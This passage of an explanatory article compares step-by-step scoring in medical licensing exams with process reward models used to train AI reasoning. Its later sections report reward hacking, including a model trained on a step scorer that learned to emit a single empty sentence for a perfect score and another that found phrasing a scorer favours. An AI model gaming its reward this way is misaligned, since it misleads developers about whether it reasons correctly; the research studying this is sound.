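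A fast response might come from an expert, for example. That's unlikely for most of the very fast responses in PIAAC, since hardly any were correct. But the results don't rule out that some people moved on quickly because the question was confusing or because they found the screen hard to use.

Maddox and Zumbo present no new data, so they can't say how often the usual labels are wrong. Their proposal also doesn't remove the need for quick decisions. PIAAC's statisticians have to choose how to score a five-second skip, and they can't interview everyone who skipped. They could still record the skip as "left within five seconds" instead of "disengaged", which would keep the scoring rule the same without assuming why the person left.

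### Patterns without a theory

Provasnik raises a more basic doubt about whether researchers know what the patterns in their logs mean. He discusses a NAEP mathematics item for which analysts recorded the order in which students dragged objects across the screen. Patterns in that order seemed to separate high scorers from low scorers. But the students also had calculators and scrap paper, so they could have worked out the answer before dragging anything. Provasnik thinks this undermines any conclusion drawn from the order.

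He also describes a 2017 study by Perez and others, in which about 100 students experimented with an electric circuit kit. Some students paused, tested a circuit with two resistors, paused again and then built. This sequence appeared in the work of 20 of the 38 students who learned productively and 7 of the 36 who did not. The researchers concluded that well-timed pauses give students a chance to reflect and plan.

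Provasnik calls the study impressive but sees its narrow scope as a sign of how much work remains. Almost half of the productive learners managed without the sequence. Provasnik is more confident about using logs to check how items work and to find recording faults, which require fewer assumptions about what people were thinking.

He recommends that researchers define what they want to measure before they search the logs, preferably using a theory. A 2024 review of 221 studies of process data from large tests suggests that many don't. Studies that proposed new models of response times were rarely based on a psychological or educational theory, and most studies of action sequences weren't either. About half of the studies of disengagement, guessing and similar behaviour mentioned no theory at all. The reviewers still considered the use of theory relatively common in educational measurement,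 with room for improvement.

Research on writing was an exception, because most of those studies used a model of how people plan, draft and revise. In 2018, for instance, Deane, Roth and others divided students' work into stages. Students typed fluently and paused between sentences while drafting, but typed slowly and changed individual words while correcting their text. A researcher who knows the stage can therefore treat slow typing as a normal part of correction rather than a sign that the student is struggling to write.

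## What happens when a test gives marks for the steps?

Few of the people in the studies so far earned marks for how they worked. In medicine, examiners have scored doctors' steps as well as their conclusions since the 1960s. One reason is that a correct diagnosis can come from poor reasoning. Another is that scoring only the conclusion can't show learners where their reasoning went wrong, according to the *Power of Community Webinar Report* (2026) from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops licensing tests for US doctors.

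### Patients on paper

The patient management problem, popular in the 1970s, was a paper simulation of looking after a patient. McGuire described it in 1974 in *The role of evaluation and examinations in Colleges of General Practice*. The doctor reads a short complaint in everyday language and chooses actions from a list. For each action, the doctor rubs an opaque coating off the answer sheet to reveal the result, such as a laboratory report, and uses it to decide what to do next. Harmful choices lead to complications, and the exercise can end with the patient's death. McGuire wanted such tests because conventional examinations mostly measured recall, which had little to do with skill in solving problems.

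The answer sheet recorded every choice, so examiners could score the whole route. *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem item formats* (Norcini, Swanson and colleagues, 1985) describes how the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists, did this. A committee sorted every option into one of six categories, each with a weight. The weights below are the board's usual ones, but the two candidates are invented.

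| Committee's view of the option | Weight | Chosen by a thorough trainee | Chosen by an experienced doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicated and essential | +10 | 6 | 6 |
| Indicated but not essential | +5 | 8 | 2 |
| Neither indicated nor contraindicated | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Not indicated but harmless | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| Not indicated, and expensive or somewhat dangerous | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Not indicated and dangerous | −12 | 0 | 0 |
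| **Total score** | | **90** | **70** |

Both candidates take all six essential steps and could reach the same diagnosis. The trainee scores 20 points more for asking extra questions, even though five of them are useless.

These weights also reward guessing. Suppose a candidate thinks that a test is either indicated but not essential, with probability *p*, or useless but harmless. Ordering it raises the expected score if

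5p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which is true whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. A candidate who wants marks should therefore order many tests that are probably useless.

*Medical problem-solving assessment* (Vu, 1979) reviews similar complaints about a scoring system that McGuire helped to develop. Marshall objected that candidates who went straight to the diagnosis scored no higher than those who first collected a lot of unnecessary information. He proposed a maximum mark for each section, so that extra questions would earn nothing. Vu also doubted that adding up weights could capture the difference between a choice that kills the patient and one that causes discomfort. Under the board's weights, two essential steps outweigh a dangerous one.

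In *Physician Decision Making Over the Telephone* (Sloane, Egelhoff and colleagues, 1985), actors phoned 28 doctors who were on call after hours. The more experienced doctors tended to have shorter calls, ask fewer diagnostic questions and spend more time on what the patient should do. The study covered only 31 calls, so these are trends rather than precise estimates, but they show why a scoring key that rewards questions could give experienced doctors lower marks.

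Experienced clinicians did not always score higher than juniors on patient management problems. *Assessing Clinical Reasoning* (Thampy, Willert and Ramani, 2019) lists this among the reasons for the format's decline. But the scores were not meaningless, since Vu describes a study in which interns did better than third-year medical students. Training may raise scores while people are learning which steps to take, but no longer do so once they learn which steps to skip.

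The format also encouraged extra steps. Norman and Feightner (1981), in *A comparison of behaviour on simulated patients and patient management problems*, gave 65 final-year students cases on paper and cases with people trained to act as patients. Students chose between 20% and 150% more options on paper, depending on the section of the case. A printed list reminds people of questions they would not think of, so a high score on paper may overstate what a candidate would do with a patient.

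### From one case to the next

*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reviewed more than 30 years of studies and found little evidence for a general reasoning process. If clinical reasoning were a general skill, a doctor who dealt well with chest pain would usually deal well with joint pain too.

Julian (1990), in *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations*, gives figures from trials of a computer simulation that NBME was developing. Scores on different cases had an average correlation of only 0.35. A test can still be reliable, meaning that it would rank the same people similarly if they took it again with other cases, but it needs many cases. For *k* cases with an average correlation *r*, the reliability is approximately

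R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Eight cases give a reliability of 0.81, close to the 0.80 and 0.75 that Julian reports for the obstetrics and surgery tests. The examiners would need about 17 cases to reach 0.90.

Some early reliabilities looked much better, and Vu cites figures of 0.75 to 0.85 for tests with a single long problem. But the choices within a problem depend on one another, so a candidate who starts on the right path will tend to make several good choices in a row. This consistency doesn't show that the candidate would do well with a different patient. Norcini and colleagues avoided this issue by treating each case as a single item.

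In the board's examinations of 1980 to 1982, four hours of patient management problems had a reliability between 0.63 and 0.70, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for four hours of multiple-choice questions. Candidates can answer dozens of multiple-choice questions in the time that two or three patient management problems take, so the multiple-choice questions sample far more of medicine.

For the time they took, patient management problems seem to have measured little that the questions missed. After a correction for unreliability, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.93. Norcini and colleagues also used both scores to predict how training directors rated the candidates. Of the variation in ratings that the scores explained, patient management problems alone accounted for 3% to 13%.

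These simple cases gave candidates the patient's history at the start, and Norcini and colleagues concede that the cases may have been little more than "glorified MCQs". *An evaluation of a computer simulation in the assessment of physician competence* (Norcini, Meskauskas and colleagues, 1986) tested a richer format in which doctors typed their own questions to a simulated patient. This format was no more valid than the other two, and multiple-choice questions were still the most reliable.

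Van der Vleuten's *Assessment of professional competence* reports that researchers later found weak correlation between cases in practically every method of assessing doctors, not just paper tests. But most of the inconsistency may be within cases rather than between them. In 2006 Norman, Bordage and colleagues analysed a test with several questions about each case and found that about 80% of the error came from differences between questions within the same case. A candidate might choose the right test for a patient and then the wrong drug, so a good score on one step may be limited evidence about the next.

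Experts also take different routes through the same case. In *General overview of the theories used in assessment*, Schuwirth and van der Vleuten (2011) conclude that examiners making important decisions learn more from the outcome than from the process, because experts agree more on the answer than on how to reach it. They recommend scoring many outcomes, including essential intermediate ones, rather than questioning candidates in depth about how they solved a problem.

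### The doctors with the lowest checklist scores

By the 1990s, medical schools often used the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through timed stations. At many stations they interview a standardized patient, an actor trained to present the same complaint to every candidate. The examiner may fill in a checklist of steps, such as asking how the patient sleeps, or give a global rating of the whole performance.

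*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared the two methods using 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each person did two 15-minute interviews with standardized patients who had psychiatric problems, and an examiner scored each interview with both a checklist and a global rating. The family physicians had the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

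The usual explanation is that experienced doctors ask a few well-chosen questions and skip the ones that no longer matter. For example, a patient's first answers might rule out a condition and make five items on the checklist unnecessary. A doctor who skips those items loses five marks, while a student who asks about them anyway gets full credit.

The participants' diagnoses make the study harder to interpret. They gave one after two minutes and another at the end, and all the groups became more accurate, with no significant difference between them. The physicians' shortcuts therefore did no detectable harm, but their better global ratings did not come with better diagnoses either. The examiners may have recognised real skill in interviewing, or a confident manner may have impressed them. With 14 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

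Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise*, looked for a better measure in the interviews themselves. Using the same design, they coded everything participants said by type. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the experts', but the only statistically significant difference between the groups was in their use of summary statements, in which the doctor repeats back what the patient has said. The researchers concluded that the patterns of expertise were too subtle to capture by counting and classifying.

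### In defence of checklists

The 1999 result rests on two stations in one specialty. Wood and Pugh tested how far it generalises by giving a nine-station OSCE to internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Three rounds of the examination gave them data from 27 stations. At only one station, rating-scale scores rose with training while checklist scores did not. At 13, both rose equally.

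This is good evidence that checklists can detect progress during training. It is weaker evidence about experts, because the study tested no group comparable to the practising physicians who did so badly in 1999. Both studies could be right, since fourth-year residents may still work through the full routine that older doctors have abandoned.

In 2015 Ilgen and others reviewed 45 studies that used checklists and global ratings to measure the same thing. They found that the evidence for checklists was better than earlier work had suggested. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) point out in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* that the review counted only checklists whose items had two possible scores, such as done or not done. Many newer checklists have fewer items, give partial credit and put more weight on the steps that matter most. For example, a candidate might get full credit for measuring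 blood pressure to within 5% and half credit for within 10%.

In the key-features approach, examiners score only the steps that decide how well the patient is treated. The trainee and the doctor in the earlier example would then tie at 60 points, since both took all six essential steps. Unnecessary steps no longer earn marks, but the examiners have to be right about which steps are essential, and an expert who used a sound alternative to one of those steps would still lose marks.

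Homer and colleagues tested the effect of weighting by recalculating the real scores of about 260 final-year medical students in Leeds on 13 stations, using a simple scheme in which every item had the same maximum. This changed whether eight students (3%) had to take a further 12 stations. The researchers estimate that these eight made up 30% of borderline students, assuming that a tenth of the class was borderline.

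The weighted scores also agreed better with the examiners' overall grades. But the same examiner gave both the grade and the item scores, so this isn't independent evidence that the weights were right. And the simple scheme removed partial credit from some items, so weighting may not explain the whole difference.

### Scoring the licensing simulations

The computer simulation from NBME's trials became part of Step 3 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in 1999. Candidates type their orders for tests and treatments, which avoids most of the cueing caused by the printed lists of options in patient management problems. They also move a simulated clock forward to see the results.

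In the trials, a committee listed the actions that a candidate should take or avoid in each case, with partial credit for timing and sequence. Julian describes how NBME checked these lists against the candidates' results. Sometimes the list required one action to follow another, but the highest scorers ordered both at once. The committee could then correct the list instead of marking the best candidates down.

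Even a good list doesn't determine how much each action should count. For the live examination, NBME first took the weights from expert judgment. Doctors read the records of a sample of candidates and rated each performance as a whole. A computer then counted the helpful and risky actions in each record, grouped them by importance, and used regression to find the weights that best predicted the ratings. A simplified version with invented weights is

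predicted rating = 1 + 1.0 × essential actions + 0.2 × useful actions − 1.5 × risky actions

A candidate who took four essential actions, five useful ones and one risky one would get 1 + 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 4.5. Once NBME had the weights for a case, the computer could score thousands of candidates without further ratings, much as a process reward model trained on human judgments can score new reasoning.

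In a 1995 study of seven cases, Brian Clauser and others found that regression scores were much closer to the experts' ratings than simple counts of actions were. The regression scores matched an independent committee's pass-fail decisions as well as the ratings did. In the first years of the live examination, the regressions predicted ratings slightly better than they had in the trials. The ratings were less reliable than in the trials, though their reliability improved over time.

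Regression can miss important steps. If every candidate in the sample takes a life-saving step, that step can't explain any difference in their ratings, so it may get no weight. And because the formula adds up actions, a candidate could make up for a serious delay with several minor useful orders.

USMLE later moved to rules, in which experts state what a candidate must do to earn each score. USMLE's *Computer-based Case Simulations* describes the current method as algorithms based on expert doctors' criteria. One of its practice cases is a 65-year-old man with a tension pneumothorax, where air trapped in the chest collapses a lung and puts pressure on the heart. The candidate should examine the chest, release the air with a needle at once, insert a chest tube and then take an x-ray to check the tube.

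How an extra test affects the score depends on what it does to the patient. Ordering a blood count doesn't change the score, but ordering an arterial blood gas test before the patient is stable lowers it, because the test could delay treatment. A rule could also cap the score of anyone who delays the needle. In other cases the right course is to wait, and candidates lose marks for doing too much. This improves on the scoring weights of the 1980s, which deducted two points for any useless but harmless action and still let candidates pad their answers with extra actions.

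When Clauser and others compared rules with regression in 1997, both matched the experts' ratings closely, but regression was somewhat closer. The advantage of rules is that a doctor can read one and object to it, whereas a regression weight may depend on which candidates happened to be in the sample. Agreement with the ratings doesn't prove that either method measures good care. If the raters gave too much credit for thoroughness, the regression would reproduce their mistake, and experts could write the same preference into the rules.

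### Working for the marks

The USMLE tells candidates that unnecessary orders can lower their scores and that a correct action may earn nothing if it comes too late. It also warns that people who haven't practised with the software are likely to be at a disadvantage. Some of the difference in scores therefore reflects preparation for the format rather than the skill being tested, which is known as construct-irrelevant variance.

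Some examiners believe candidates do things just to earn marks. *Examiner perceptions of the MRCGP recorded consultation assessment for general practice licensing* surveyed examiners who had marked recordings of trainee family doctors in the United Kingdom. One complained that "Candidates should not be rewarded for turning a 2-minute consult into 10." This is one examiner's impression, and a slow consultation may come from nerves or inexperience. The extra options that students chose on paper in 1981 are equally ambiguous, since the students may have wanted marks or may just have been reminded of those options by seeing them listed.

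The evidence from tutoring software is better. These programs split a mathematics problem into steps, check each one and offer hints. In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues watched students use such a program in class and recorded how often they "gamed the system" by exploiting its feedback and help to get correct answers without learning the material. Some students clicked through the hints until the program gave them the answer. Others kept guessing until it accepted an answer. In both cases the program ended up with a complete set of correct steps.

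Students who gamed often scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after the researchers accounted for the students' prior knowledge. No other kind of off-task behaviour was nearly as strongly linked to poor learning. This is strong evidence that a finished set of steps can hide a lack of understanding. It doesn't establish that gaming caused the poor results, because students who were already confused may have been more likely to game.

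Baker's group also found that some students who gamed the system still did well on the test. They may have been hurrying through steps they already knew, as the family physicians seem to have done when they skipped questions.

In a 2006 experiment, the group tested software that responded to gaming by giving students extra exercises on the material they had skipped and showing a cartoon character that looked displeased. Students who used this version gamed less than a comparison group, which is more direct evidence that people adjust how they work to what a program detects and penalises. But this was classwork, where the worst penalty was more exercises, so the experiment can't show how far candidates would go in an examination that decides whether they may practise medicine.

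## What does a step score measure when an AI model is trained on its reasoning?

Medical examiners found that a key for marking steps can favour the wrong candidates. Developers face the same risk when they train an AI model on its reasoning and use a process reward model to mark the steps. The reward model learns from labelled steps, so what its scores measure depends largely on where the labels came from.

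### From a solution to a score

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, includes a problem about Alice and Bob, who each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball from his bag into hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The table condenses a model's solution, and its scores are invented.

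| Step | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alice can pick any of 5 balls and Bob any of 6, which makes 30 ways | Correct | 0.99 |
| The bags match only if the two balls have the same colour | Correct | 0.97 |
| There are five colours, so this can happen in five ways | Incorrect | 0.90 |
| The probability is 5/30, or 1/6 | None | 0.95 |

The third step is wrong because Bob now has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, and returning either one makes the bags match. That gives ten ways, so the answer is 1/3.

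To build a scorer, a developer first splits solutions into steps, usually at line breaks. Models use line breaks inconsistently, so a step may contain part of a thought or several thoughts. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test for scorers, used a language model to divide every solution again to make the steps more even.

Next, someone labels the steps, usually stopping at the first mistake, which is why the last step above has no label. Its arithmetic is right, but it starts from a wrong number, so people could reasonably disagree about whether to call it correct.

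The developer then trains a model to predict the labels. For each step, the model takes the problem and the solution so far as input and estimates the probability that the step is correct.

To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores. Multiplying them estimates the chance that every step is correct, here 0.82. Taking the minimum gives the score of the lowest-scoring step, here 0.90. Both are high because the scorer in this example missed the mistake, as the real one did.

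The product of the step scores slightly favours short solutions. Ten steps scored 0.98 each have a product of 0.82 and thirty have a product of 0.55, but the minimum is 0.98 in both cases. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' main test, where 78.2% of problems were solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

Developers can use the combined score to choose the best of several solutions. They can also use step scores as a reward in training.

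### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. In each case the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer decided which to keep.

| What the model learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
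|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then step scores | Scorer trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on final answers got nearly as many answers right as models trained on human solutions, but more of those right answers relied on a wrong step. The last column is imprecise because raters often disagreed. The 3.5% figure would be 0.5% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters objected to it, and 6.5% if one objection were enough.

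The scorer trained on answers therefore did about as well as the one trained on steps. Uesato and colleagues were surprised that its scores agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the answer labels it had learned from. They caution that this may be specific to their dataset. A wrong step rarely leads to the right answer in such easy problems, so a scorer can predict whether the answer is right by checking the steps.

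Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from a set of competition questions called MATH, and many more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The scorer reached 78.2% by choosing one of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, choosing solutions by their step scores gave the correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two scorers had learned from different solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions.

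This is strong evidence that step labels help a scorer choose solutions with right answers. However, Lightman and colleagues never used these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results can't show what such training does to the model's reasoning.

### Labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so many developers produce them automatically. A model continues the solution several times from the step in question, and a computer compares each final answer with the known one. The label is

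label = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes this fraction, called a soft label, from a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Some developers require more successes for a positive label. In *ReARTeR* (2025), for example, more than half of the continuations must succeed.

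Suppose a model has to find the remainder of 2¹⁰⁰ divided by 7. The remainders of 2, 2², 2³ and so on repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 1. Since 100 is one more than a multiple of 3, the answer is 2. The table compares two possible steps, using invented results for eight continuations from each.

| Step | Is it correct? | Continuations that succeed | Soft label | Label if one success is enough | Label if more than half must succeed |
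|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The remainders repeat 2, 4, 1, and 100 is a multiple of 3." | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct | Correct |
| "2¹⁰⁰ is 1,267,650,600,228,229,401,496,703,205,376. Now divide by 7." | Yes | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct | Incorrect |

The wrong step is easy to repair, because checking whether 3 divides 100 reveals the slip. The correct step leaves a long division that most continuations get wrong, so its soft label is lower than the wrong step's. A rule that labels a step correct only if more than half of its continuations succeed would mislabel both steps.

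The label is still a sensible forecast, because a model that has written the wrong step is more likely to finish with the right answer. This helps when deciding which partial solution to continue. But the label measures the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is correct.

This chance also depends on the model that writes the continuations. If that model never made mistakes in long division, the second step's label would rise to 1 even though the step was the same. Similarly, the share of pupils who answer a question correctly depends on the pupils as well as the question.

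Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate. If the true chance is 50%, the label has a standard error of about 0.18, so values between 0.3 and 0.7 will be common.

Correct steps are most likely to get low labels in hard problems. Lightman and colleagues' model solved one trigonometry problem in only 0.1% of its attempts. If a correct first step left the chance of success at about that level, all eight continuations would fail 99% of the time, and the step would get a label of zero. *ReARTeR* reports that zeros are frequent on difficult questions and switches to a stronger model for the continuations to reduce them. *MM-PRM* (2025) also acknowledges that a correct step may get a low label in a difficult problem, but treats the soft label as useful information about difficulty.

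A faster method depends more on continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a binary search for the first mistake, which begins by testing a step in the middle of the solution. If any continuation from that step succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests instead of 16, but a single continuation that repairs an earlier mistake can send the search to the wrong half.

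### Choosing answers and finding mistakes

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether this difference matters in practice. They work on Qwen, Alibaba's AI models, and had first built a scorer from automatic labels. They then trained similar scorers on labels from three sources and gave each one two tests.

In the first test, the scorer chose one of eight solutions, and the researchers counted how many of the chosen solutions had the right final answer. The second test, ProcessBench, contains 3,400 expert-checked solutions. The scorer has to find the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer that accepts every solution gets zero.

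| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers when choosing from eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three scorers rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The scorer trained on continuations was slightly better than the others at choosing right answers but clearly worse at finding mistakes, as we would expect if it had learned to predict success. However, the differences on the first test are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three scorers.

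ProcessBench helps explain the reversal. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for a set of Olympiad problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A scorer that correctly rejects these solutions may get a lower score on the first test for doing so.

Scorers trained on automatic labels rarely reject solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. One trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of continuation labels, found the mistake in 3.8% of such solutions in ProcessBench, while the scorer trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found that several public scorers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that these scorers mostly score the answer. The experts' labels support this conclusion, because they place many of the mistakes early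 in the solution.

These results also affect how to combine step scores. If three steps in a row each leave a 50% chance of success, the chance after the third is still 50%, but multiplying the scores gives 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum for scorers trained on continuations, but worse for the other scorers.

Their solution was to keep only the examples where the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first mistake was. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting scorer found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The two scorers they released reached 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they asked to check each step, reached 87.9.

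More recent work also finds that automatically generated step labels can work poorly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reported that a new training method beat an ordinary step-trained scorer on ProcessBench by 9.2%. But Qwen's 2025 scorer, which had learned from far more step labels, had the best overall result, and a scorer trained on automatically generated labels did very badly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that automatic labels can be worse than those from people or judges, and that keeping only examples on which the labels agree helps.

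For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, adding up to two more if the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed only 48% of the time. The benchmark therefore covers mistakes that experts can agree on, and scorers may do worse on disputed ones.

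Its solutions also come from models released by 2024. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses recent Olympiad problems and mistakes that much stronger models made on their own. PRMBench, described in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), labels the type of error in each step, but language models inserted those errors and people only checked them.

A single F1 score can also hide how a scorer fails. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses "strictness" for a scorer's general tendency to accept or reject steps, much as some examiners are more severe than others. In Zhang and colleagues' results on Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd accepted 95% of sound solutions and located 4% of mistakes, while the one trained on their own continuation labels accepted 54% and located 12%. Low labels for sound steps in hard problems would produce the second scorer's results. But Math-Shepherd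 also uses continuation labels, and the scorer trained on it accepted nearly all sound solutions, so these labels don't always make a scorer severe.

### Length, thoroughness and familiar form

Patient management problems gave marks for each useful question, so a candidate could gain by asking more. Multiplying step scores doesn't reward extra steps, because no score exceeds 1 and another step can't raise the product. If the solution's score is instead its lowest step score, an extra step changes the result only when it scores lower than every other step.

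Adding up step scores can reward a model for writing more steps, since ten steps with a score of 0.9 earn 9 points and twenty earn 18. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that models can exploit step scorers more easily than answer scorers by writing long but empty steps. But longer traces aren't enough to show that a step scorer is at fault. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero also wrote longer traces as it trained, although its training rewarded only the final answer and its format.

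Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct and reasonable but did not advance the solution. Such steps resemble a thorough trainee's harmless but useless questions. In an early phase, the labellers followed solutions that kept adding neutral steps and made "frustratingly slow progress". Lightman and colleagues scored neutral steps as correct, which worked slightly better than scoring them as wrong when a solution's score was the product of its step scores. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) also give redundant steps their own category, "OK", below "GOOD".

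The labelling rules may penalise expert shortcuts too. Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked a step negative if it contained a calculation they could not easily verify. Under the VersaPRM rules, a step is "BAD" if checking it takes extensive effort, even if it is right. A correct shortcut that a good mathematician would take can therefore get the same label as a mistake, much as experienced doctors lost checklist marks for skipping questions. The rules have a sound rationale, since people can't supervise reasoning they can't follow, but they make the score measure how easy a step is to check as well as whether it is correct.

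Familiarity with a reference solution could also influence the labels. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the final answers but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method. Zheng and colleagues provided reference solutions because even experts with doctoral-level training hesitated over hard problems without them, but told the experts to check every step. Neither study measured how much a reference solution influences labellers.

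*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers by editing solutions and measuring how the score changed. The score should stay the same when only the wording changes, but fall when the reasoning no longer fits the question. The table shows the average change for a scorer from Qwen and one from Skywork, whose scores range from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
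|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording or length had little effect on either scorer's scores, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But Skywork's scorer often failed to penalize false assumptions, and removing the question barely changed the scores from Qwen's. The small effect of removing the question may be partly reasonable, because a reader can check "3 + 3 = 6" without knowing the question.

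Qwen's scorer gave scores 0.85 lower when the numbers no longer matched, so Tiwari and colleagues go too far, at least for that scorer, when they conclude that these scorers detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. The results for unrelated questions are unclear. The researchers write that Skywork's scorer reliably caught the swap and Qwen's mostly missed it, but the averages in their table suggest the opposite.

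### When the score becomes the target

The solutions scored in the table above did not come from models trained to score well. In training, a model produces many solutions and becomes more likely to repeat whatever the scorer rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake. The score can then rise without any improvement in the quality it should measure, which is called reward hacking.

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models and dropped them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) they give three reasons:

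- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

False starts in reasoning traces make the first two problems worse. A model might try x = 4, find that it fails and move on. If labelling stops at the first mistake, this useful check can count as an error. *OPV* (2025) therefore instructs the checking model to accept a step that the solution later corrects.

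Instead of step scores, DeepSeek used simple rules to check the final answer and the format. With these rules alone, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for US school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that a model can improve greatly without step scores, but not that step scores would have done worse. The researchers still thought process reward models were good at choosing among finished solutions, and they cautioned that their own failure with these models didn't prove the approach could never work.

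Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on AIME problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With Skywork's scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the model never solved more than 4% of the problems. With Qwen's scorer, the model learned to stop after one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. Its score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to zero.

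That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks only for mistakes has no reason to mark it down. This is construct underrepresentation, because the score measures correctness but not progress.

The model trained on Skywork's scorer, which estimates the chance of success, learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the score by only 0.02, so the trained model seems to have found phrases that this scorer favours. Almost all the answers during training were wrong, so the other 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning.

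The experiment was a severe test because the model was small, the problems were far too hard for it, and the reward didn't depend on the answer. Uesato and colleagues also trained a model on step scores, but they used easy problems that it could mostly solve from the start, and training lasted only five rounds. Wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 12.9%, and wrong steps stayed about as rare as before. Reward hacking is therefore a real danger, but training on step scores doesn't always cause it.

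A common precaution is to combine step scores with a check of the result. The survey of large reasoning models describes a method for training on computer code that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. A similar rule would have given the one-sentence solution no reward. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise advises against naive reliance on process reward models as the main reward. Where software can check a step directly, developers may not need a learned scorer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes such checks for reasoning written as a program. These checks are harder to fool than a learned scorer, but most reasoning in ordinary language can't be checked this way. *PRO-Step* (2026), for instance, still uses a learned scorer for questions that a model answers by searching documents. The scorer has to judge both the logic of a step and whether the documents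 support it.

Training a model on the content of its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative to the people who read it.

### Marking whole proofs

Ten months after the R1 report, DeepSeek returned to scoring reasoning with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A proof has no final number to check, so the reasoning itself has to be scored. DeepSeek trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and give the whole proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The proof therefore doesn't have to be split into steps.

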